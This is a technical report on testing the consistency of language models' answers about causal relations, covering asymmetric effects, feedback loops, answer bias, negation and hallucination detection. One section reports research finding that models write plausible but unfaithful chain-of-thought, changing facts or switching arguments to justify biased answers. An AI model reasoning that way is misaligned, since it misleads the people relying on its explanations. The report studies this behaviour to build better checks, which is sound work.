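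More often, perhaps, an effect is only partly reversible. York and Light (2017), in *Directional Asymmetry in Sociological Analyses*, took up a warning from Stanley Lieberson, a sociologist who argued in 1985 that social scientists assume reversibility without checking it. They studied electricity production in 128 countries over about five decades. When a country's GDP per person rose by 1%, its electricity production per person rose by 0.512%. When GDP per person fell by 1%, electricity production fell by only 0.238%. Their explanation is that countries build power plants and power lines while the economy is growing, and these stay in place when it shrinks. (A regression like this can't establish causation by itself, as York and Light acknowledge.)

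Both level claims are true here, but one effect is less than half the size of the other. If ratings measure strength, a 4 for growth and a 2 for decline would be fair. A reader who expected equal bars in the chart would suspect an inconsistency.

York and Light also give an invented example in which even the levels of x and y have no fixed relation. Each time x rises from 10 to 11, y goes up by 2, and each time x falls back to 10, y goes down by 1. If y starts at 10, it is 11 after the first round trip and 12 after the second, though x is back at 10 both times. So one can't tell what y is when x is 10 without knowing the history.

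These cases are probably not rare. In *Asymmetric Fixed Effects Models for Panel Data*, the sociologist Allison (2018) doubts that symmetry makes sense in most applications, and asks whether the happiness people gain by marrying equals what they lose by divorcing. *The Symmetric Fallacy* treats irreversibility as one of several kinds of asymmetry. For instance, an increase and a decrease might both push the outcome the same way, as when any change to a nurse's shifts leads to more mistakes. "Higher A causes higher B" and "lower A causes higher B" would then both be true as claims about change.

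Lieberson pointed out, in a passage York and Light quote, that data from a single time can't show whether a causal relation is symmetrical, because that takes at least two points in time. The data that Zhang and colleagues used for their user studies have this limitation, since each row describes one county in 2019. If a model gives a 4 to "more doctors cause longer lives" and a 1 to "fewer doctors cause shorter lives", it may have made an error or described an irreversible effect, and an analyst can't tell which from these data.

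### Effects in both directions

Zhang and colleagues use obesity and depression as their example of a feedback loop. The evidence is good that obesity raises the risk of depression, but disputed for the reverse. *Obesity and psychological distress* cites two meta-analyses of studies that followed people over time. They found that people with obesity had 18–55% higher odds of developing depression, and people with depression had a 37–58% higher risk of obesity. But a newer analysis by the paper's own researchers, using data on individuals, found no evidence that depression raises the risk of obesity. *Prospective Associations between Depression and Obesity for Adolescent Males and Females* found links in both directions among young people. The link from depression to obesity was stronger, though differences in study length may explain that.

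Researchers needed longitudinal data to test whether obesity causes depression and whether depression causes obesity, and they still disagree about the second. They could not have settled the matter by noticing that the two claims look like rivals. If a model affirms both claims, its answers match the two earlier meta-analyses, and if it affirms only the first, they match the newer one.

"A causes B" and "B causes A" can both be true. They seem to contradict each other because a causal graph without cycles allows only one arrow between two variables. But a change in A this year can change B next year, which changes A the year after, and a graph with a separate node for each variable in each year can show this without a cycle. Researchers also study graphs that do have cycles. *Sign Identifiability of Causal Effects in Stationary Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2026) examines when the sign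 of a single arrow can be identified in such graphs, a question that would make no sense if a loop were a contradiction.

Zhang and colleagues handle a loop by splitting it into two graphs, partly on the grounds that the direction of causation may differ between people, or for one person at different times. That is a good reason if obesity leads to depression in some people and depression leads to obesity in others. But in a true loop, each condition contributes to the other in the same person, so either graph alone leaves out one of the two effects.

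The reversed question is also hard to judge because a statistical association always holds in both directions, while a cause doesn't have to. Bolt, Renooij and van der Gaag (2012), in *Upgrading Ambiguous Signs in QPNs*, list this as the symmetry property of Wellman's networks, meaning that an influence of A on B has the same sign as the influence of B on A. Suppose that 40 of the 50 counties with many doctors are long-lived (80%), compared with 10 of the 50 counties with few doctors (20%). Then 40 of the 50 long-lived counties have many doctors (80%), compared with 10 of the 50 short-lived ones (20%).

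The percentages match because the groups here are equal in size, but the sign would match even if they weren't. "Influence" in these networks describes what we can infer about one variable from another. If we learn that people in a county live long, we can infer that the county probably has many doctors. It doesn't follow that lengthening people's lives would bring in more doctors.

### Groups with opposite effects

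Bolt and colleagues also invented a small example in which training makes fit people more likely to feel well and unfit people less likely. In a population where 40% are fit, 39% of those who train feel well, compared with 51% of those who don't. The answer to "Does training make people feel better?" is therefore yes for fit people, no for unfit people, and no for the population as a whole.

The overall answer depends on the share of fit people in the population. The difference between 39% and 51% changes linearly with that share, and because training helps fit people, the difference must become positive once the share is large enough. Bolt and colleagues call the overall sign "situational", meaning that it holds only for the current state of the network.

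VanderWeele and Robins proved the stricter result that the arrow from A to Y has a sign, in their sense, only if no other direct cause of Y can divide the population into groups in which A has opposite effects. By this standard, many arrows in public health should probably have no sign, and most of the template's level questions about them would have no fully correct answer.

Opposite effects can also occur within a single group, through different mechanisms. In one *CausalChat* example, a county with more primary care doctors has more opioid prescriptions, because doctors write them. GPT-4 also suggested that more doctors could mean fewer prescriptions, by giving patients access to other treatments. If both mechanisms operate, each level claim is true of one of them. Wellman's rule for adding parallel influences gives a question mark for a plus and a minus, because the signs alone don't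 show which mechanism is stronger.

More specific questions would remove some of these ambiguities. Instead of asking whether higher A causes higher B, an analyst could ask whether a typical American county with its present number of doctors would have a higher life expectancy today if it had had 10% more doctors for the past ten years. This wording specifies the population, period, starting point and comparison, as well as the overall effect through all mechanisms. But the question is much longer, and the analyst would have to rewrite it for every edge.

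### Applying this to the published rule

Two variables can each affect the other, but Sng and colleagues' rule for reading charts gives "high A causes low B, and low B causes high A" as an example of a logical inconsistency. Suppose A is the share of people in poor health and B is their income. Poor health leads people to lose their jobs, and low income makes it harder to stay healthy, so both claims are plausible and together describe a vicious circle.

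A causal loop can reinforce or dampen a change without containing a contradiction. Wellman combines influences along a chain by multiplying their signs, so two minuses make a plus. If A lowers B and B lowers A, a rise in A therefore leads to a further rise in A. A loop with one minus and one plus dampens changes instead. For example, if poor health shortens lives, and longer lives leave more people in poor health because more of them are old, a rise in poor health tends to limit itself.

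If "causes" meant only "makes more likely" in the statistical sense, each half of the example would imply the other, by the symmetry that Bolt and colleagues describe. A model that confuses causation with correlation will therefore tend to affirm both halves of such a pair wherever it has learned a negative correlation. That model deserves distrust, and the pair may be a useful reason to question it further. But a model that correctly describes a vicious circle would also affirm both halves, so the pair alone isn't enough to tell the two models apart.

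The clause on equal ratings has the opposite problem, because it removes causal claims that the model made. When a model gives a 4 to both general questions, the verdict of "no causality" contradicts both answers. If the two variables do affect each other, the verdict is wrong about both directions.

The rule mainly tests for hallucination by looking for a mismatch in dominance between the general and the level ratings, but only some mismatches are contradictions. In the GPT-3.5 chart described earlier, only the general ratings favor one variable. If the level ratings are all weak, the answers support an effect without supporting a direction for it, which is possible if the effect is J-shaped or differs between groups. In the Mixtral chart, only the level ratings favor one variable. If the two general ratings are equally weak, the answers contradict each other, because they support a direction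 for an effect but reject the effect itself. If the two general ratings are equally strong, the answers are compatible, because they support effects both ways and one of these is rated higher when the question specifies the levels.

Dominance is the wrong thing to compare, because it sets the two directions of causation against each other. Reversed claims are independent, so unless the analyst has ruled out feedback, every contradiction among the ten questions lies within a single direction, either among questions 1 to 5 or among questions 6 to 10. For the effect of poor health on life expectancy, a check based on the logic would work roughly as follows:

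- A low rating for question 1 (changing poor health changes life expectancy) and a high rating for any of questions 2 to 5 is a contradiction.
- High ratings for both question 2 (more poor health causes longer lives) and question 3 (more poor health causes shorter lives) are a contradiction unless the effect changes direction or differs between groups. The analyst can ask about each possibility.
- A high rating for question 3 and a low one for question 4 (less poor health causes longer lives) is a contradiction if "less" means less than there would otherwise have been. If it means less than before, the damage may simply be permanent.
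- High ratings for question 3 and question 9 (shorter lives cause more poor health) are compatible, even though they have exactly the form of the inconsistency that Sng and colleagues describe. Question 9 may well deserve a low rating, but the reason would have to come from evidence about health.

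## Why models give conflicting answers to opposed questions

Suppose a model answers that a better food supply lowers violent crime in American counties, then answers a reworded question by saying that changing the food supply leaves crime unchanged. At least one answer is wrong. The analyst would like to infer that the model lacks information about how food affects crime, which would be a good reason to ignore it and go back to the data.

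The check is meant to detect ignorance, but a well-informed model can also give conflicting answers about food and crime. It may be biased towards yes or no regardless of the content. It may mishandle a "not" in one of the questions. It may draw on a study of grocery stores for one wording and a study of policing for the other, and answer sensibly from each. Or the question may be ambiguous, in which case both answers can be right.

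### Yes to both, or no to both

The most thorough study of such conflicts used non-causal questions about rivers, films and books. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2026) tested models with pairs such as "Is X bigger than Y?" and "Is Y bigger than X?". Unless X and Y are equal, exactly one correct answer is yes. Reversed causal questions can both have the answer yes, since A and B may affect each other, so these pairs give a cleaner test than most of the Stony Brook template could.

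The 4,834 pairs cover 29 properties, such as the length of a book or the release date of a film. The researchers left out obscure items, chose values that were close but clearly different, and removed ambiguous questions. Fifteen frontier models from six developers answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step each time. The baseline was a pretrained model that had not been trained to follow instructions.

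Arcuschin and colleagues call a pair unfaithful when the reasoning a model writes down doesn't seem to be what produced its answers. A pair had to meet three criteria:

- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points. This is the same as giving one answer, yes or no, in at least 15 of the 20 responses.
- Across all questions about that property and comparison (say, which of two books is shorter), the model's answers departed by at least 5% from an even split between yes and no.
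- The question with the lower accuracy was one whose correct answer went against that lean.

The accuracy criterion excludes random guessing, because a model that guesses will be right about half the time on both questions, so its accuracy will hardly differ between them. The other criteria exclude conflicts that go against the model's general lean. The rates therefore count only conflicts that look like answer bias, whereas the Stony Brook check would also flag guessing.

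GPT-4o-mini had the highest rate of unfaithful pairs (13.49%), followed by Claude 3.5 Haiku (7.42%) and Gemini 1.5 Pro (6.54%). Models that think at length before answering had much lower rates: 0.37% for DeepSeek R1, 0.14% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.04%, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a thinking budget of 1,024 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The pretrained baseline, Llama 3.1 70B, had a higher rate (3.25%) than its instruction-trained relative, Llama 3.3 70B (2.09%), so training models to please users can't be the whole explanation. The rates also didn't simply follow accuracy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and an older Claude 3.5 Sonnet were about equally accurate, but the newer model had about four times as many unfaithful pairs (1.84% against 0.45%).

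On earlier versions of the dataset, models gave conflicting answers at rates between 3.2% and 19.6%. After five rounds of inspection and filtering to remove ambiguous questions, the range was 0.04% to 13.5%, which suggests that ambiguous questions had caused nearly all the apparent conflicts for the most consistent models. "Does a higher food index cause lower violent crime?" is much less clear than asking whether one book is longer than another, so ambiguity probably accounts for a larger share of the conflicts in a causal chart.

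The written reasoning usually looked plausible for both questions. Often the model changed the facts, for example by giving the same film two release dates, each supporting the answer it gave. In other cases it changed its argument. The researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It said no because the river is in the Northern Hemisphere and the salt flat is in the Southern. The same reasoning gives yes to the reverse question, but the model said no again, arguing that "south of" means little for places on different continents. It said no in 198 of 200 responses to the first question and 126 of 200 to the reverse.

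Eight models had at least 30 unfaithful pairs each. In the median model, 52% of these pairs showed altered facts alone and 45% showed switched arguments. A median of 18% showed switched arguments while the facts stayed the same.

Arcuschin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't established whether bias causes the conflicting answers. A change of wording may change which facts a model recalls, and different facts may then lead it to different answers without any bias. They doubt that this explains most cases, because models tended to give the correct value for one wording and a wrong one for the other, and because they found traces of the bias in a model's internal state before it began to reason. Different recall also can't explain the pairs in which a model used the same facts but switched its argument. But in most of the pairs the facts did change, so different recall could still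 explain at least some of the conflicts. An analyst can't find the source of a conflict by reading the model's explanations, since a model can write a coherent one for either answer.

Answer bias may be linked to ignorance. Raising Claude 3.7 Sonnet's thinking budget from 1,024 tokens to 64,000 slightly increased its rate of unfaithful pairs. With the small budget, at least one of its ten responses ended in "unknown" for 27.1% of the questions, compared with 6.5% with the large budget. About 80% of the pairs that were unfaithful with the large budget had received an "unknown" with the small one, compared with at most 54% of all pairs. The number of unfaithful pairs is small, but conflicts seem to be concentrated where the model knows little and, given more time, makes up reasons for a yes or a no.

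### Leaning towards one answer

Answer bias is easier to measure when the right answer doesn't depend on facts about the world. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) gave 29 models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4-mini, short arguments containing words such as "probably" and "might". They switched off step-by-step reasoning wherever they could. For example, "Ann must be at the party" implies that she is probably there, but "Ann might be at the party" doesn't.

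They scored each model by the lower of two accuracies, its accuracy on questions where yes is correct and its accuracy on questions where no is correct. A model that always answers yes scores 0, and a coin toss scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%. These scores include negated questions, which bring separate problems, but only ten models scored above 50% on affirmative questions alone.

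The two accuracies also allow a rough separation of knowledge from bias. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share *k* of the questions, and says yes to the rest with probability *b*. Then

accuracy where yes is correct = *k* + (1 − *k*)*b*

accuracy where no is correct = *k* + (1 − *k*)(1 − *b*).

The two add up to 1 + *k*, so *k* is their sum minus 1, and *b* follows from either line. Applied to the affirmative questions, this gives:

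| Model | Accuracy where yes is correct | Accuracy where no is correct | *k* | *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 89.2% | 87.0% | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.4% | 64.8% | 0.64 | 0.98 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 67.1% | 88.7% | 0.56 | 0.26 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 99.7% | 3.0% | 0.03 | 1.00 |

By this estimate, when the models lack the relevant knowledge, Opus is nearly neutral between yes and no, Sonnet almost always answers yes, and GPT-5.4-mini mostly answers no. The tiny Qwen model has almost none of the relevant knowledge and answers yes to everything, yet its overall accuracy was 54.8%, which looks like modest competence.

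The formula assumes that the two sets of questions are equally hard, and here they may not be. Sonnet's 64.8% could come from one tempting logical fallacy rather than a bias toward answering yes. For example, it might infer from "Ann will probably come" and "Ben will probably come" that both probably will.

Suppose a model has no information about a causal edge and answers yes to each question about it independently with probability *b*. If exactly one of two opposed questions should be answered yes, the model gives both the same answer, and so contradicts itself, with probability *b*² + (1 − *b*)². This probability is 50% if *b* is 0.5 and 82% if *b* is 0.9, so a bias toward yes or no makes the model's lack of information easier to detect with such pairs.

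But few pairs in the Stony Brook template are of this sort. "A raises B" and "A lowers B" can both be false, so only two yeses count as a conflict, which happens with probability *b*². An ignorant model will therefore conflict 81% of the time if its *b* is 0.9, but only 1% of the time if its *b* is 0.1. With the lower *b*, it will usually answer no to both questions and look like a model that has good reason to think A has no effect.

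*Document-level Causal Relation Extraction with Knowledge-guided Binary Question Answering* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early measure of causal inconsistency. Models were asked whether one event in a text caused another, then asked again with the events swapped. The inconsistency rate was the number of pairs with two yeses divided by the number with at least one. For single events, two yeses are a contradiction, because each event would have to come before the other. GPT-3.5 had a high rate. A fine-tuned Flan-T5 model that also received details of who and what took part in each event had a rate of 1.0, evidently a percentage. But the measure largely ignores noes, so a model that rarely says yes can score well without understanding the text. The measure would also wrongly count two yeses as inconsistent for variables such as obesity and depression, which may affect each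 other.

It is hard to predict which way models lean. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that in English they lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement. He had expected them to agree too readily, as people do in surveys. He asked five models questions about legal texts, first as a choice between two options and then in several yes-or-no forms, including "do you agree" and "do you disagree". He found no clear pattern in German and Polish.

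Braun's counts may reflect a tendency to reject statements rather than a tendency to answer "no". Offered both options, GPT-4o chose the first 2,129 times and the second 1,265 times. Asked whether it disagreed with the first option, it answered "no" 1,476 times. Braun treats this as an increase because he compares it with 1,265. But "no" here means accepting the first option, so the matching count is 2,129, and GPT-4o answered "no" less often than its own choices would imply. The same holds for the other four models. The neutral question always listed the same option first, which may have inflated the 2,129. By contrast, Hasan and colleagues found strong tendencies in both directions, depending on the model, so an analyst has to measure the tendency for the model and wording at hand.

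### Questions with "not"

Adding explicit negations to the template would make its logic stricter, but badly worded ones would also produce conflicting answers. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that" or "Is it invalid to conclude that" with the same questions beginning "Is it not correct that" or "Is it not valid to conclude that". Average accuracy was 52.3% with the prefix "in-" and 33.6% with "not". Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 20.8% for Claude Opus 4.7 and from 78.5% to 17.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

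Sonnet scored 17.5% on the "not" form, whereas a confused model would score about 50%, so Sonnet must be interpreting the questions consistently in a way that the scoring counts as wrong. Most English speakers would interpret them the same way. If someone asks "Is it not correct that smoking causes cancer?", a yes normally means that smoking does cause cancer. Hasan and colleagues suggest that the ambiguity of the "not" form confuses the models, which can't be quite right for Sonnet. Braun notes a similar ambiguity in "don't you agree".

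Recent models handle clear negation well. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests on 350 families of logically related questions, with "cannot be determined" allowed as an answer. GPT-5.4 was consistent on 98.6% of the negated versions, but on only 86.6% of whole families, which also include passives, double negatives and other rewordings. More reasoning effort did not change GPT-5.4's whole-family figure, but it raised GPT-5.4-mini's from 60.3% to 85.4%.

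Each additional wording gives a model another chance to answer inconsistently. If nine answers each had an independent 98.6% chance of being consistent with a tenth, all nine would be consistent with it only 88% of the time. A ten-question check will therefore flag some edges that the model can judge correctly.

Small models have much more trouble. In *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models*, Seo, Moon and Lim (2025) had GPT-4o insert a single "not" into statements so that faithful ones became hallucinations and vice versa. After checking, they kept 1,950 pairs of original and negated statements. Four open models with at most 8 billion parameters then judged whether each statement was a hallucination.

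On the 1,200 pairs taken from question answering, dialogue and summaries, Mistral 7B's accuracy fell from 63% to 51% when the statements were negated. It correctly identified 578 of the 600 negated statements that were hallucinations, but accepted only 39 of the 600 that were faithful. It called almost every negated statement a hallucination, and the formula above gives it a *k* of 0.03. When given four worked examples and asked to reason step by step, all four models still scored between 46% and 54% on these negated statements. Editing facts into one model's parameters also helped little.

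This bias is worse for the analyst than one that produces conflicting answers. A model that rejects negated statements regardless of their content will reject "a higher food index does not cause lower violent crime". If it also affirms that a higher food index causes lower violent crime, its two answers agree, and a false causal claim passes a test that looks strict.

Researchers have begun to locate the step that fails inside the model. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026) studied two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Phi-4 Mini, by giving each a premise and a claim and asking whether the claim must be true, must be false, or can't be determined. The premise supplies the only fact needed, so missing knowledge can't explain a wrong answer.

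They proposed that the models work out whether the premise and the claim describe the same event (*m* = 1 if so, 0 if not) and whether both affirm or both deny it (*ρ* = +1) or one affirms and the other denies it (*ρ* = −1). The product *mρ* gives the answer: +1 for true, −1 for false, 0 for undetermined. Given "Mary did not open the shop", the claim "Mary opened the shop" yields −1, so it is false. The claim "Mary opened the letter" describes a different event, so it yields 0 with or without the "not" in the premise.

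To test this, Doan and colleagues found a part of the model's internal state that seemed to carry one of these quantities and replaced it with the same part from a run on another prompt. When they replaced the part for *ρ* and the events matched, the answer changed as predicted in more than 99% of cases. What they learned from "did not" also carried over to "never" and "failed to". So these models do represent negation.

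Models did worse on ordinary sentences. Doan and colleagues took 155 sets of four examples from a standard collection, each set covering every combination of affirmed and negated premise and claim. Qwen3-8B answered 80.2% of the individual examples correctly, but got all four right in only 54.8% of the sets. For Phi-4 Mini, the figures were 54.8% and 18.1%. The researchers suspect that recognizing the same event in different words may be an important bottleneck. If that is also true of causal questions, it is a reason to keep variable names identical in every wording, rather than changing "food environment index" to "access to groceries".

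A model can also answer a negated question wrongly after processing the negation correctly. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) reports that two other small open models process "not" correctly in their middle layers, but some attention heads (components that move information between words) in late layers then promote the answer that would fit the sentence without it. Disabling attention in the late layers greatly improved accuracy on negated prompts.

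### Conflicts over causes

*Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (Allein, Pineda-Castañeda and colleagues, 2025) is the closest study to the analyst's situation. Nine models, including GPT-4o, o1 and DeepSeek R1, filled in the steps between causes and effects that people mention in online arguments about climate change. Allein and colleagues split the resulting chains into 83,688 links, such as the one from excessive rainfall to flooding. Each model then answered four yes-or-no questions about each of its own links: whether the first event causes the second, the same question in the passive voice ("Is flooding caused by excessive rainfall?"), and both questions again with the events swapped.

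The models confirmed most of the original links, and their answers to active and passive wordings mostly agreed. Disagreement between the wordings was 0.09 to 0.24 on two measures where 0 means identical answers. For the reversed links, it rose to between 0.25 and 0.51, and the models judged about half of them to be causal. Allein and colleagues suspect that the models rely on the order in which events are mentioned, because texts usually mention a cause before its effect.

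Part of this contrast follows from how often models say yes. If a model said yes to each of two wordings 90% of the time, independently, its answers would disagree in only 18% of cases, but if it said yes half the time, they would disagree in 50%. Good agreement on the original links may therefore show little more than that models say yes to what they have just proposed. The worst results on the reversed links are about what random yes-or-no answers would give.

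Accepting half of the reversed links doesn't amount to a 50% error rate, because some causal links run in both directions. Allein and colleagues point out that pollution harms trees, and the loss of trees can lead to water pollution. The active and passive versions are a cleaner test, since they mean the same thing and contain no "not". If a model answers them differently, one answer is wrong, whether or not the causal link is real.

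The Stony Brook charts contain ratings rather than yes-or-no answers, and ratings can conflict because models judge degree inconsistently. In *Nuance Matters*, Cui, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models 1,970 cause-and-effect pairs, such as closer global economic integration and wider income disparity. For each pair, they supplied one factor that would strengthen the relation and one that would weaken it. Each model wrote two milder and two stronger versions of each factor, then ranked all ten factors.

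GPT-4o ranked a strengthening factor above a weakening one in 96% of the possible comparisons. (Cui and colleagues call the difference between strengthening and weakening "polarity", but this report uses the word in another sense.) Among the strengthening factors alone, its ranking matched the order in which it had written them for 66% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. That is a Kendall's τ of 0.32 (the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order). The best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, matched its own order for about 80% of pairs. If a chart gives poor health a 4 in one pair of bars and a 3 in another, the difference may reflect only this inconsistency in how models rank factors that work in the same direction.

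A model may also answer from familiar word associations without considering the causal structure. *CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) pairs similar questions that involve the same three things but have opposite correct answers. For example, the correct answer is "no" when the question is whether more umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season, and "yes" when it is whether the monsoon season causes both. Other sets use the same wordings with the answers reversed, so that a model can't infer the answer from the topic or the wording.

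A Llama model with 3 billion parameters got between 53% and 63% right on tests where always answering yes would score 50%. Training it on correct answers to one question of each pair barely helped with the other question, where it scored between 52% and 66%. Training it to write out the causal structure before answering raised accuracy to between 69% and 89%. Placing an irrelevant passage before the reasoning then lowered its accuracy by 16 percentage points on average, so it still depended partly on surface wording. These results come from one small model, but the balanced design would suit any test of causal questions.

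### Control questions

On Gao and colleagues' news stories, GPT-4 was right on 94.7% of causal pairs and 41.4% of non-causal ones, which gives a *k* of 0.36 and a *b* of 0.92 by the formula for knowledge and bias. Either a tendency to say yes to any question or a tendency to see causes where there are none would produce these numbers.

A question on which yes means "no effect" would separate a bias towards yes from a tendency to assume causation. The analyst could ask, "Would violent crime stay the same if the food index changed?", which also avoids the word "not". A model biased towards yes will answer yes again, contradicting its earlier claim that food affects crime. A model that tends to assume causation will answer no, which is consistent with its earlier claim but quite possibly wrong.

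If the model gives yes as its answer to both questions, it may be answering yes by default because it has learned nothing about food and crime, or its bias towards yes may be strong enough to override what it has learned. Further questions would help distinguish these explanations.

| Control | Result if bias overrides knowledge | Result if the model doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| The same wordings about settled relations, half with an effect and half without | Conflicts appear here too, mostly in one direction | Few conflicts appear here |
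| Both claims side by side ("Which is right?"), in each order | The model picks the same claim both times | The choice depends on the order or varies from run to run |
| The same wordings about invented variables | The answers differ from those about food and crime in at least some wordings | The answers look much like those about food and crime |

Nobody can know anything about invented variables, so a model's answers about them show what it says by default. Hasan and colleagues describe earlier work that measured a model's default answer using an input with no content, then corrected for that default. Allowing the answer "cannot be determined" is a weaker control. When Arcuschin and colleagues let models answer "N/A", the rate of unfaithful pairs fell slightly for most models, but the problem remained.

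The other sources of conflict need different controls. To test for mishandled negation, the analyst can state the fact in the prompt, as Doan and colleagues did, and see whether the model still gets the negated question wrong. To test for differences in recall, the analyst can have the model list once what it knows about food and crime, then attach that list to every question. If the conflict disappears, different recall was probably the cause. To reduce ambiguity, the analyst can write a longer question that names the counties, the period and the size of the change.

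The analyst needs to test the settled relations and the invented variables only once for each model and set of wordings, but must run the side-by-side comparison for each doubtful edge, which makes twelve questions instead of ten.

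## Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Suppose the analyst asks the model every question about food and crime, including the controls, and finds no conflict among the answers. The model outputs "yes" when asked whether a better food supply lowers violent crime and whether a worse one raises it, and "no" when asked whether crime would stay the same. The causal edge between food supply and violent crime now looks more credible than it did after a single "yes".

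When a model supports a causal relation under opposed wordings, that agreement makes the relation more probable if two conditions hold. First, the model must affirm real relations more often than false ones. Second, its errors under opposed wordings must be partly independent, so that a model that wrongly affirms a relation in one wording will often fail to support it in another.

The premise about information is easy to satisfy. Even GPT-4's poor record on Gao and colleagues' news stories satisfies it, since GPT-4 affirmed a larger share of the causal pairs than of the non-causal ones. The premise about independence is much harder to establish, and the value of agreement depends almost entirely on it.

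### What a second answer is worth

Suppose 30 of 100 candidate relations are real, and the model answers yes to 90% of the real ones and 40% of the false ones. It then answers yes to 27 real relations and 28 false ones, so 49% of its yes answers are correct.

The analyst asks a second question about each of these 55 relations. If the errors are independent, the second answer supports 90% of the 27 real relations and 40% of the 28 false ones, which leaves about 24 real and 11 false. The probability that a relation supported by both answers is real is then 68%. If the errors coincide, the second answer supports all 55 relations and the probability stays at 49%.

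Ten independent answers that agree would raise it to 99.9%. A figure that high isn't justified for the edge from food to crime, because all ten answers come from one model trained on one body of text and so aren't independent.

The cases in between follow from a short formula:

odds after agreement = odds before × *r* / *q*

The second answer supports a share *r* of the model's true yeses and a share *q* of its false ones. With independent errors, *r*/*q* is 0.9/0.4, or 2.25. If the second answer supports 90% of both, agreement is no evidence of truth, even though the model sometimes contradicts itself. If it supports 90% of the true yeses and all of the false ones, agreement slightly lowers the probability that the claim is true, to 46%. That could happen if the false claims are common in the training text and the true ones are obscure.

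Kumar and colleagues' filter over five prompts raised the share of correct edges from 25% to 33%, which multiplied the odds that an edge was correct by about 1.5.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this example. If errors are independent, the second answer fails to support about 3 of the real relations and 17 of the false ones. A conflict therefore lowers the probability that a relation is real from 49% to 14%, while agreement raises it only to 68%.

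The share of candidate relations that are real also matters. A graph with many variables has far more pairs than edges, so perhaps only 10 of 100 candidates are real. One yes then raises the probability that a relation is real to 20%, and a second independent answer in support raises it to 36%, so the relation is still probably false after two matching answers.

### Bias and false associations

How often the errors coincide depends on their cause. One cause is answer bias. Under the earlier formula for knowledge and bias, a model that affirms 90% of real relations and 40% of false ones might answer half of all questions from knowledge and say yes to 80% of the rest. If it answers each of those remaining questions independently, the probability that a claim is true when the answers agree depends on which answer counts as support.

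| Why the model affirms false relations | Second question | Probability after agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | Any | 68% |
| Bias towards yes | One where a yes supports the relation ("Does lower A cause higher B?") | 52% |
| Bias towards yes | One where a no supports the relation ("Does A have no effect on B?") | 76% |
| A false association learned in training | Any | 49% |

A second yes from a model that answers yes by default adds almost no evidence, but a no adds a lot because it goes against the bias. Asking about the explicit negation of a claim therefore exposes a pure yes-bias. When the model affirms both a claim and its denial, the relation is real 30% of the time, the same share the analyst started with, so these answers provide no information about whether the relation is real.

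A false association can also produce consistent answers. If a model has learned from its training text that bad food causes violent crime, all its answers draw on that association. It will say yes when asked whether worse food raises crime or whether better food lowers it. It will say no when asked whether crime would stay the same, and it will reject the statement that bad food does not cause crime. Anyone who held the false belief and reasoned correctly would give the same answers. False associations therefore pass the test more reliably in models that handle negation better.

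### Stable and unstable errors

Research on hallucination in general also distinguishes stable errors from unstable ones. A model repeats a stable error when someone asks again or rewords the question, whereas an unstable error changes from one attempt to the next.

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, call answers that are both wrong and arbitrary "confabulations". For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might sometimes name the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes the wrong one, KRAS G12D, given identical instructions. Farquhar and colleagues distinguish confabulations from errors learned from mistaken training data and from systematic failures of reasoning.

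The detector samples ten answers to a question and groups them by meaning, counting two answers as the same if each implies the other. It then computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of answers in a group. In a simplified version that just counts answers, ten answers with one meaning give an entropy of 0, and an even split between two meanings gives 0.69. The detector flags an answer as suspect when the entropy is high.

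Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, the detector had an average AUROC of 0.79. AUROC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one, so guessing gives 0.5. The result is useful, and better than the 0.69 or 0.70 of the alternatives Farquhar and colleagues tried. But the average covers both kinds of error, and they say their method doesn't help with systematic ones.

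In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked four open models trivia and science questions, then drew 15 more answers to each question a model got wrong. They counted an error as stable if all 15 meant the same as the first answer, and unstable otherwise. Semantic entropy detected unstable errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92, but its AUROC on stable errors was only 0.36 to 0.54.

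Much of that fall follows from the definition. An error that never varies has the lowest possible entropy, so no correct answer can have lower entropy. Other kinds of detector also got worse, which is more telling. Asking the model whether its own answer was true gave an AUROC of 0.67 to 0.85 on unstable errors and 0.53 to 0.75 on stable ones. Even a classifier trained on the model's internal states was usually worse at detecting stable errors.

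Tan and colleagues also counted errors in nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes. Unstable errors were much rarer in the larger models, while stable errors were about as common or slightly more common. If this pattern continues in even larger models, stable errors will make up a growing share of all errors, and agreement will become less useful for identifying wrong answers.

Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion, although it covers few models. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports a positive correlation between a model's self-consistency and the correctness of its majority answer in all twelve combinations tested, but none of the correlations exceeded 0.6. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, GPT-4.1 had the highest average consistency (0.89) and the weakest correlation (0.20). When its consistency was at least 0.8, its majority answer was wrong 48% of the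 time.

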